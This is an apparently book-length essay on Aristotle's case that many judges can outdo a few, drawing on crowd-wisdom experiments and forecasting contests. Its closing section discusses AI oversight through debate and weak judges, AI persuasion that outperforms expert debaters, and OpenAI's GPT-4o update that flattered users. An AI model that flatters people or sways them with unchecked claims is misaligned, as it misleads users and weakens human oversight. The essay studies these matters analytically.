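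If Caplan is right that voters' mistakes about economics are systematic, the mistakes lean the same way and don't cancel out. If 60 per cent of the 900 uninformed voters choose the wrong answer, only 360 choose the right one. With the 100 informed voters, the right answer gets 460 votes out of 1,000 and loses. Even a slight lean is enough, since the right answer loses once more than about 56 per cent of the uninformed voters choose the wrong one.

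Jason Brennan, whose book *Against Democracy* argues for epistocracy, takes a similarly low view of voters. Some political scientists reply to such critics that poorly informed people can vote sensibly by using shortcuts, such as following a party or group they trust. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *NDPR Discussion of Against Democracy* (2017), Brennan answers that these political scientists vindicate voters only by setting a very low standard for democracy to "work", or by generalising from contentious examples. Shortcuts also make votes less independent, because thousands of people who follow the same party will repeat its mistakes.

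A systematic error damages each result differently. In Condorcet's theorem, it can push voters' chance of being right below 50 per cent, where adding more voters makes the majority worse. In the model of ten parts, it may cause everyone to miss one part, or so many people to report an imaginary fault that it passes even a rule requiring two witnesses. In the identity for guesses, it is the shared error of 30, which averaging does not remove. In Hong and Page's relay, it violates the assumption that nobody makes things worse. If a fourth person joins Anna and Ben and sincerely believes that the plan worth 50 is better than the plan worth 100, the group will never settle on the best plan.

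Caplan's case assumes that economists are a fair standard for judging voters' beliefs, which Schwartzberg disputes. Even if Caplan is right about economics, voters who are wrong about foreign trade may still be good at judging whether a treasurer took a bribe. No single value of p would then describe them on both questions.

It also does not follow that a few well-informed people would do better. Brennan himself agrees that democracy has been the best form of government so far. The few can share a bias as easily as the many, especially if they went to the same schools and own the same kind of property. Twenty graduates who would all profit from the same tax cut may know more economics than their neighbours, but their twenty votes on that tax provide little more evidence than one vote would.

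## What do experiments on group judgement show?

Researchers have tested parts of Aristotle's claim by asking groups questions with known answers and comparing the group's result with its members' individual answers. Some tested whether a crowd outperforms its best judges, and others whether people judge better after hearing from one another.

### Galton's ox

At a cattle show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, with prizes for the closest guesses. The statistician Francis Galton discarded thirteen defective entries and ranked the other 787 (*Vox Populi*, 1907). The middle guess, or median, was 1,207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of less than one per cent. Galton used the median because a majority of the competitors would have rejected any other figure as too high or too low.

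The result was even better than Galton thought. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found copying errors. The ox weighed 1,197 lb, the corrected median guess was 1,208 lb, and the mean was exactly 1,197 lb. One competitor also guessed 1,197 lb, so the mean tied with the best individual guess. Galton's table implies that about one competitor in ten came closer than the median.

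The competitors included butchers and farmers, so it is unclear whether they count as "the many". A letter titled *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* (Perry-Coste, 1907) immediately objected that the result was the voice of the experts, not of the people. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, that some of the guesses were wild, and that people who know little about horses still bet on them. But he admitted that he had no facts to test this with, and suggested that future cards ask for the competitor's occupation. Without that information, nobody can say whether the amateurs' guesses made the group's estimate more or less accurate.

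The competition also tests only part of Aristotle's argument. The guessers never met, and Galton thought it an advantage that no oratory had influenced them. They also all judged the same thing, whereas the members of Aristotle's audience judge different parts of a play. In nearly all the later experiments, too, everyone judges the same thing, so the results are better evidence about the benefit of having many judges than about the benefit of having judges who notice different things.

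### Everybody, the best one and the best few

A crowd's combined judgement is rarely better than its best member's. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) covers 15,455 contests in which professional economists forecast the American economy. The mean forecast beat every participant in only 1.5 per cent of contests, and the median did so in 2.6 per cent.

Comparing a group's judgement with that of a contest's winner is harsh on the group, because nobody knows who will win until the contest is over. A city that wants its best judge to decide has to pick him beforehand. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, give an example of how badly this can go. In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about fifty economists whose forecasts the *Wall Street Journal* published. In the next half-year he came 34th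 for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

Mannes and his co-authors compared three ways of using a group: follow the member with the best record, average everybody, or average a few members with the best records. They trace the first to Socrates, who says in Plato's *Laches* that good decisions rest on knowledge and not on numbers. They used 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, which nearly 1,400 people had made in laboratories, and about 28,000 economic forecasts from 1969 to 2009. To compare results across questions, they expressed each method's error as a percentage of the average member's error. If members are wrong by 12 degrees on average and the mean of their estimates is wrong by 8, averaging everybody scores 67.

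| Whose answer | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 100 | 100 |
| Member who did best last time | 88 | 85 |
| Member with the best record so far | 75 | 90 |
| Mean of everybody | 63 | 79 |
| Mean of the few who did best last time | 66 | 74 |
| Mean of the few with the best records so far | 58 | 76 |

The whole crowd beat the single best judge in both sets of data, however the researchers picked that judge. But groups of the best two to ten judges did about as well as the whole crowd, and sometimes slightly better. The mathematics predicts this, because several good judges can correct one another's mistakes. In the fuller version they published in 2014, the three researchers recommended groups of about five.

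These results support the many less than they seem to, because the people in each crowd were fairly similar in ability. When an expert is far more able than everyone else, following the expert is plainly right. As Mannes and colleagues say, when someone has a heart attack in a restaurant, the other diners should ask for a doctor and not take a poll. Plato would reply that ruling a city is a similar case. The economists were all professionals, so their figures compare many experts with a few.

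According to *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2016), the average of two guesses by the same person tends to be better than one guess. The benefit is smaller than that of asking somebody else, presumably because a person's second guess repeats many of the errors in the first.

Most people share Plato's instinct to look for the expert. Mannes and colleagues showed eighty students the past results of eleven economists and paid them for the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all eleven picked the single economist 80 per cent of the time. Others, who could pick any number of economists, mostly chose small groups. Only 16 of the eighty did better than they would have by always choosing the average. In another survey, 67 of 96 people thought that averaging five forecasts would give an error no smaller than the average forecaster's,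 although errors in opposite directions can cancel.

According to research reviewed in the same paper, people can often tell who the better members of a group are, but not who is best, and they mistake confidence and talkativeness for knowledge. That makes it safer to choose several people than one. The Athenians elected ten generals a year and may have protected themselves in this way without knowing the statistics.

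The best experimental evidence for the few comes from forecasting tournaments, in which large numbers of people estimate how likely various events are and are scored once the outcomes are known. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. They measured each person's contribution by comparing the group's accuracy with and without that person's forecasts. They then dropped everyone who made the group less accurate and gave more weight to those who helped more. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than those of the whole crowd weighted equally. The improvement came from finding people who consistently outperformed the crowd, so ability persisted from one question to the next.

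Tournament organisers can also group people with outstanding records into elite crowds. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares such crowds with less select ones, using two methods of combining forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and the organiser combines them. Elite crowds outperformed the others by a margin substantially larger than the difference between the two methods.

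Ordinary people still gain from voting together. In *Collective intelligence of random small crowds*, workers recruited online each answered single questions from an intelligence test, and the majority's answer counted as the group's. Groups of six scored on average one standard deviation above the general population. That is better than most individuals but not the cleverest, since about 16% of people reach that level alone. Larger groups scored higher, but the gains shrank as the groups grew.

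### Seeing one another's answers

Aristotle says that the many judge better when they come together. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested the mildest form of coming together. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, in separate cubicles, and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest.

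When students saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also moved from the middle of the range towards its edge. Suppose twelve advisers are estimating a number of murders. Their first answers run from 100 to 400, but after hearing one another they settle on figures between 150 and 190. A minister who listened to them would be more certain than before, even though the true number, 198, now lies outside the range.

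"Undermine" is still a strong word for this result. By the identity for averaged guesses, if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall too. So the typical student improved, even though the group did not. The same thing happened in an online game in which groups of six guessed proportions. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) reports that the typical participant's error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one look at the others' answers and to 9.8 after a second.

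Whether the group improves may depend on who influences whom. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had people estimate quantities online, such as the number of gumballs in a jar, and then revise their answers after seeing those of the people they were connected to. In some groups everyone had the same number of connections, and in others one person was at the centre. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The groups with equal connections became more accurate, while those with a central person moved towards that person's estimate and were as likely to get worse as better.

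Groups of equals improved because the people furthest from the truth tended to change their answers most. Suppose the true number is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, so that their average is 130. If each moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 115, 130 and 145, and the average stays at 130. But if the first person trusts her answer and stays at 100 while the others move as before, the average falls to 125. She has more influence on the average because she kept her accurate answer, although nobody knew she was right.

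An Athenian assembly had thousands of listeners and a handful of speakers, so it looks more like a centralised group, in which a few members influence the rest. The Athenians followed Themistocles to victory at Salamis, but they also took Alcibiades' advice to invade Sicily, where they were defeated.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. However, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those in Zurich and on the gumballs. They found that equal influence helped when the first guesses clustered evenly around a middle value, but that groups did better if some members had extra influence when a few people guessed far too high.

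Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 90 and the tenth guesses 1,000. Their mean guess is 181. A leader picked at random will usually be one of the nine, and giving that person's guess extra weight pulls the result back towards 90. But the group could get 90 without giving anyone special influence, simply by using the median. The choice between mean and median matters a great deal on such questions. In Zurich, the students' mean guess for the number of murders was 838, and their median was 170.

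Evidence from outside the laboratory favours separate judgements. Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings, used to let users see other forecasts before making their own. Researchers worked with the site to vary what users saw, and analysed 2,516 people's forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the forecasts people made without seeing any others were so clearly better that Estimize changed its rules. Since October 2015, users have had to post their own forecast before they can see anyone else's.

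### Giving reasons

None of those people could explain themselves. They saw numbers, whereas citizens who come together can also say why they believe something.

Reasons matter most when the obvious answer is wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. The ball costs 5p. Learning only that most of the room said 10p will make someone surer of the mistake, whereas they can check an explanation for themselves. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments that support the point about sharing answers alone. Groups that swapped answers could easily settle on a wrong one when the question made it compelling. People who admitted at the start that they were unsure learned more than those who were confidently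 wrong.

Hugo Mercier and Nicolas Claidière have studied whether discussion makes large groups wiser. They distinguish problems whose solution someone can demonstrate from questions of fact and questions of ethics. Discussion helps most reliably with demonstrable problems, because one person who has the proof can convince everybody else. The villagers with the poisoned well were in a similar position, since each could see that the tannery explained the illness once all the facts were known.

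Estimates are harder, because nobody can prove by argument that an ox weighs 1,197 lb. But Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that when people discussed their estimates in small groups, the average of a few groups' conclusions was more accurate than the average of a large crowd of individuals. This is probably because people correct one another's mistakes within a group, while separate groups still make different mistakes, which partly cancel. If the citizens debating the sea wall sat at sixty separate tables, the persuasive contractor could mislead only the people at his table.

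It is less clear that the talking itself made the difference. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, points out that Navajas and his colleagues didn't compare discussion with a simple exchange of numbers, though their participants reported that giving arguments was an important part of the discussion. In 1973, David Gustafson and others made that comparison in an experiment and found that discussion helped while written feedback did not. But their groups were very small, and they answered more than once while people working alone answered only once, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

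### A weight is not a policy

Galton thought the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. In his memoirs he was more careful, with good reason, and called the guesses analogous to votes in a democracy only "under reservation".

Suppose a town is considering a lower speed limit. Three residents estimate that it would prevent 4, 8 and 12 injuries a year. The town can average these estimates and later compare the result, 8, with the hospital's records. The residents also disagree about how much delay they would accept to prevent one injury. The town can average those answers too, but no later event will show that the average was right. When people want different things, averaging their answers produces a compromise rather than cancelling out errors. Cohen believes that political decisions can be correct, but even someone who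 agrees can't use these experiments to prove that majorities find the correct ones, because nobody has an independent record to check them against.

The people who guessed the ox's weight also had nothing to gain from a high or low figure. If the town had planned to tax the owner by the pound, he and his friends would have had a reason to guess low. The experimenters in Zurich paid participants for accuracy and took care to give nobody a reason to mislead the others. In politics, people have many reasons to mislead each other and are rarely paid for being right.

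People's influence on one another can also distort judgements of music, one of Aristotle's own examples. Lorenz and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with an online music market, in which people could see how often others had downloaded each song. Almost any song of average quality could become a hit, because early downloads attracted later ones, so the researchers couldn't tell from the final ranking which songs were good. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that people copy one another even more on matters of opinion than on matters of fact, though their own experiment doesn't test this.

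The few best judges are also hard to identify without a record of who was right. Tournament organisers can pick out the best forecasters because hundreds of forecasts prove right or wrong within months. A statesman makes a few large decisions whose results take years to appear and are hard to trace to him, so a city has much less evidence for deciding who its best judges are. The success of elite forecasters supports rule by experts only on questions where someone has kept a record like the tournaments'.

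Some political questions are more like guessing the ox's weight, because they have a correct answer. A treasurer either took a bribe or did not, even if the jury never learns which, and an enemy has a definite number of ships. The experiments are therefore more relevant to auditing officials, a task Aristotle gave the people, and to establishing the facts behind a policy than to choosing a city's aims.

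### Count first or talk first?

For estimates, it is safest to have people write down their answers before anyone speaks. This takes little effort, and a group that talks afterwards can compare its new answer with the old one. The median is usually the better summary when a few wild guesses are likely. If the group has reliable records of past accuracy, it should listen mainly to the few people who have done best, rather than to just one of them.

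Talking first makes more sense when people hold different pieces of the answer, when someone may be able to prove a point, or when the right option isn't yet on the list, as with the poisoned well. Several small discussions are probably better than one large one, as long as the groups don't hear from each other until they finish.

A democracy can't easily keep its citizens' judgements separate because, as Lorenz and colleagues point out, people learn what others think from open debate, the press and opinion polls. Athenian juries did so only in part. Jurors all heard the same speeches, so they could all be misled in the same way, but they voted without conferring, and no juror could follow his neighbours simply because they all seemed to agree.

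## Could pooled human judgement check a single superior intelligence?

Aristotle did not expect to meet a man who surpassed everyone else combined. Several technology companies are now trying to build a machine that would match the full range of human intelligence, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems already equal skilled people at some kinds of judgement. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to write answers.

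*AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) takes two arguments for democracy from Aristotle. One is the pooling argument, which defends democracy by its results. The other is that there is value in people governing themselves together "without a boss". On this view, every citizen can reason well enough about public affairs to take part, and respecting that ability means letting citizens decide, even when they don't choose the best option.

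If a machine judged better than the many, the argument from results would support deferring to the machine. The argument from self-government would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the many being the best judges.

Ober and Tasioulas want people to use AI as an "intelligent tool". It could pick a random sample of citizens to serve on a council, circulate proposals and measure support for each. It could also give every citizen the same information, in whatever form each finds easiest to follow. They want responsible people to monitor it, and they warn against AI "becoming the expert that makes important decisions".

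But a system that briefs everybody could determine the result of a vote even if it made no decisions itself. If it leaves out the same fact in every briefing, thousands of citizens will make the same mistake, and counting their votes won't correct it.

People might check such a system in three ways:

1. They might judge better than it does.
2. They might catch its mistakes, even if they could not do its work.
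3. They might judge whether its results are good, and decide what it should aim at.

Plato's argument for the wise is strongest against the first of these. Election and audit, the powers Aristotle argues the many should have, depend more on the other two.

### Can people still forecast better?

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because the outcomes are soon known. Metaculus, a website where people predict public events, regularly compares its best human forecasters with forecasting bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots both answered 99 questions between January and April 2026. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

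For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus took the median of each team's forecasts. To score the bots, it divided the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, took the natural logarithm and multiplied by 100. If the bots gave an event a 60 per cent chance, the professionals gave it 66 per cent and it happened, the bots scored −9.5.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
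|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means roughly that when the professionals gave a 50 per cent chance to what happened, the bots gave it 41 per cent. By 2026 the equivalent figure for the bots was over 49 per cent. A gap that small could easily be luck, although 99 questions are too few to show that the two teams were equally good. The professionals still did better on 64 per cent of the questions, and nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. The teams' overall scores were close because the bots won by larger margins on the questions where they did better.

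Pooling helped the bots too. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots beyond ten made the team worse, and all 173 together did clearly worse than the best ten. Mannes and his co-authors found something similar in people: small groups of the best judges did about as well as the whole crowd. So the many may face a small team of the best machines, which would be harder to beat than a single machine.

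The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI systems would catch up with them in November 2026, with a margin of error from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that they probably had. If the leading system, built by Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters' median, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time.

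The Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It says this estimate grows less reliable with time, and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. It cites a randomised trial in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the result, but its objection is fair against any claim that the machines have beaten pooled human judgement at its best.

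For some questions, the Institute's test gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, which is itself a pooled judgement. Forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, followed these prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. A system that copies a crowd will be about as accurate as the crowd, but its accuracy doesn't show that the crowd is unnecessary.

In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone on the Institute's leaderboard had beaten market prices. Of the 527 forecasters listed in August 2026, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and nobody beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This is probably the best recent evidence for pooled judgement against a single superior forecaster, but bots now trade on prediction markets, so a market price is no longer a purely human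 opinion.

Some of those bots make money, which they could not do for long if the price were always right. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one company's account grew by 6 per cent in about three months, and that another developer turned $35 into $1.94m in seven months. But these are the successes that people hear about, and a market with many traders will produce some large winners by luck.

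The same article describes the first time an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, on 5 September 2026. Hundreds of entrants had made predictions on questions such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours on it.

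The Cup ranked entrants individually, so a machine could beat every person in it without beating their combined forecast. The human entrants also may not have been the best in the world. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests, but that people can no longer easily dismiss AI forecasters.

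All these contests use questions that resolve within months. An assembly deciding on a tax or a war also needs to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls these conditional questions, and reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them when the Institute tested this about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the piece thought that AI systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. So people may keep an advantage for a while on the questions that matter most in politics. But it would be unwise to rest the case for popular power on that advantage, given how quickly AI systems caught up elsewhere.

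### Catching mistakes without being the better judge

A crowd can correct an adviser who is more accurate than the crowd itself. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 99 per cent of the time. A hundred and one people answer the same questions independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, including on the questions the system gets wrong. Their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the system, but it is also right on about 98 per cent of the questions the system gets wrong.

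Under the rule for weighting voters by competence, the city should follow the system unless at least 57 of the 101 people disagree with it. The people then catch about 80 per cent of the system's mistakes and almost never overrule it when it is right. Together, the people and the system are right about 99.7 per cent of the time, more often than either alone.

As the gap in ability grows, the same crowd becomes less useful. If the system made only one mistake in a million, 68 of the crowd's members would have to disagree with it before the city should overrule it, and the crowd would catch only about 8 per cent of its mistakes. A crowd of 1,001 would catch nearly all of them, so in this model a larger crowd can make up for a very large gap in ability.

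But the model assumes that people are still more likely to be right than wrong when the system is wrong. This may not be true if the system fails only on very hard questions. If people are right 40 per cent of the time on the questions it gets wrong, the 101 people will catch almost none of its mistakes, and adding more people won't help. The best argument that no crowd could check a sufficiently superior machine is that its rare mistakes might all be ones that people would make too.

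The many could do better if somebody explained the question to them before they voted. At an Athenian audit, jurors heard an accuser and the official he accused, and did not have to investigate. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement with AI, in which two advocates argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either chooses between them.

Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers. They could quote from it, and the people judging could see which quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. When weaker language models judged instead, debate raised their accuracy from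 48 to 76 per cent.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues ran a similar experiment with human debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing both sides, and 74 per cent of the time after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. An opponent therefore helps even when neither speaker is trustworthy, because each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

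These results are encouraging for the many, but the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. A judge can close that gap by reading the right quotation. A gap in reasoning is harder to close, because the judge could look at all the evidence and still not follow the argument. Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges across several kinds of task. Debate beat a single adviser, but it improved on the judge's unaided answers mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks the results were mixed.

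Two copies of one system may also share a blind spot. If neither notices that a dam will silt up, they can debate its cost at length without telling the jury about the most important problem.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can sometimes check work that they could never have produced. According to Telling the Future, language models can now solve important open problems. If a model writes its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, mathematicians have to follow every step to check it, and they may miss a hidden gap for years. A thousand people who don't know the subject would be no help, for the same reason that Aristotle's user argument does not extend to geometry.

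In a formal proof, by contrast, the author writes each step in an exact language, and a fairly small program called a proof checker tests whether that step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program tests every step, even if there are a million. People have to trust only the checker and the rules, so it doesn't matter whether the author was brilliant, dishonest or a machine, and nobody has to understand why the proof works.

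They also have to make sure that the proof is about the right thing. Suppose a town asks for a proof that a new signalling system will never let two trains onto the same track. The machine supplies a correct proof, and the checker accepts it. But the formal definition of "train" leaves out maintenance wagons, so a wagon and an express can still collide. To find the fault, someone has to compare the definition with what runs on the railway, and a track worker may be better at that than a mathematician.

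Little of politics can be checked this way. A program can verify that a budget adds up or that a timetable has no clashes, but there is no formal definition of a just tax. But where people can write down exactly what they want, a machine's superiority is much less of a threat, because they can check its work without having to trust it.

### What happens when one system persuades everybody?

The crowd of 101 caught 80 per cent of the system's mistakes because its members judged independently. Suppose twenty of them now ask the system for its answer and repeat it. The city doesn't know this, so it still requires at least 57 people to disagree with the system. Only 81 people can now disagree when the system is wrong, and the crowd catches only about 4 per cent of the mistakes. If the city knew which twenty to ignore, the others would still catch about 68 per cent.

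Even if people don't ask the system for its answer, it might persuade them of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI persuades. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about fourteen minutes, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

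The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Points by which AI beat them |
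|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also review their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. They closed some of the gap, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments proved reliably more persuasive than the AI.

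Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds.

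Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same effect, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This weakens the hope that listeners will filter out an adviser's errors. A debate could help, since an opponent has a reason to point out falsehoods, but someone facing 37 claims will struggle to answer them all.

The effect had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence had become too small to detect. But an election or an assembly vote may come the day after the conversation, and consulting a system every week could repeatedly renew its influence.

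In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, more than three times the 6.6 per cent achieved by professional canvassers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

These experiments used paid volunteers who had agreed to a long written conversation with a stranger, and most people give political messages much less attention. The experiments also did not show that the AI led anyone into error, since the policies had no agreed right answer. An honest system that gave people more facts might make them better judges. But their judgements would become less independent either way, because one system, unlike any human speaker, can talk with millions of people at once.

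Athenian courts limited each side's speech with a water clock, so that a litigant could not win just by saying more. The experiment with short, slow messages suggests that a similar limit would work on AI, at least in a formal hearing. A city could also ask citizens to write down their own answers before they consult any system, as Estimize did with its forecasters. Both measures are easy to apply in a jury room, but very hard to apply across a whole country where people can consult an AI on their phones.

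### What users reward

Someone who uses an AI system might judge its answers better than the engineers who built it, just as a householder can judge a house better than its builder. A cook who tries a recipe from an AI, for example, knows straight away whether it worked. Companies already rely on people's judgement when they use ratings of answers to train their models.

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In its account of the mistake, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company said it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training. It thought this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, since users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt the new version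 was slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it, and the company released it.

The users were right that the answers were pleasant to read, but their ratings became a poor guide when the company treated them as evidence that the answers were good. The children on the jury in Plato's *Gorgias* make the same mistake about the pastry-cook.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with 1,604 people. Some participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the system again. The harm fell partly on the other person in the conflict, who had no chance to rate the answers.

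But users also helped end the episode at OpenAI. Many complained publicly that the new version was absurdly flattering, and the company reversed the update. People who had liked single answers disliked the system once they had used it for a few days or seen what it told others. This fits well with Aristotle's limit on the user argument. A quick rating after each answer is like a guest's opinion of the first mouthful. Users judge better when they have had time to see the results and compare them with other people's.

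Some results never become visible in that way. Suppose a system advises a government to sell its reservoirs, and water bills fall for eight years before a drought arrives. Citizens are good judges of their bills, so they will approve of the sale until the drought. A more capable system could make this problem worse by taking on longer and more complicated plans whose faults take longer to appear. It might also flatter people in ways they would not recognise.

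### Who decides what the machine is for?

Even if a machine predicted every consequence correctly, somebody would still have to choose which consequences to prefer. It could predict exactly how many fish a coastal town would lose by building a sea wall and how many floods the wall would prevent, but the citizens would still have to decide which mattered more.

In Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution*, Tasioulas argues against having a machine learn what citizens want and choose for them. He argues that democracy depends on people's considered judgements about the common good, which they form by debating as equals, rather than on their existing preferences. Even if a system could predict the outcome of that debate, nobody would be answerable for the decision. He accepts that democracies need experts, but wants them "on tap, not on top".

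He adds that people care about how someone reaches a decision as well as what it is. One AI system predicts the results of American patent cases as accurately as a leading lawyer, but it bases its predictions on factors such as the amount of money at stake and the names of the judge and lawyers. A litigant who lost for those reasons would have a grievance even if a good judge would have ruled the same way. The city that vetoed a war had a similar problem. Most citizens had accepted each reason for the war, so nobody could give the losing side a coherent explanation for the veto.

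Tasioulas's argument works best if citizens form their own aims. If they discuss public affairs mainly with a machine that can move their opinions by thirteen points in fourteen minutes, they may sincerely choose whatever it has led them to choose. They would keep formal authority over their aims, but the system, or whoever runs it, would have determined much of what they chose. So a defender of popular authority can't ignore the gap in ability by saying that the people should decide on values, because the people need some protection from persuasion before their choice can count as their own.

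The public has already had a small part in setting an AI system's aims. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants could propose short rules and vote on other people's through Polis, an online tool that Tasioulas praises for its use in Taiwan. The software searched for rules with support across groups that otherwise disagreed. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

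About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The public's version put more weight on objective and balanced answers. Anthropic trained one model on each set of principles and compared them. The two were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

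The exercise supports Aristotle in that a thousand people with no special training produced workable rules without having to understand how a language model works. But the participants had little power. The company chose the question, decided which statements to merge or leave out, and turned the rest into instructions for training. It was also free to ignore the result. Solon's citizens could at least refuse to elect a candidate, and could punish officials after they had served.

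Ober and Tasioulas worry that an elite could monopolise AI as its own tool. Hackenburg and colleagues describe how this might happen even if everyone had equal access to the most persuasive systems, because the companies that build them could decide which positions people can use them to argue for. A citizen who asks whether a machine is wiser than the many may therefore be overlooking the people who own it, and nobody has shown that they are wiser than anyone else.

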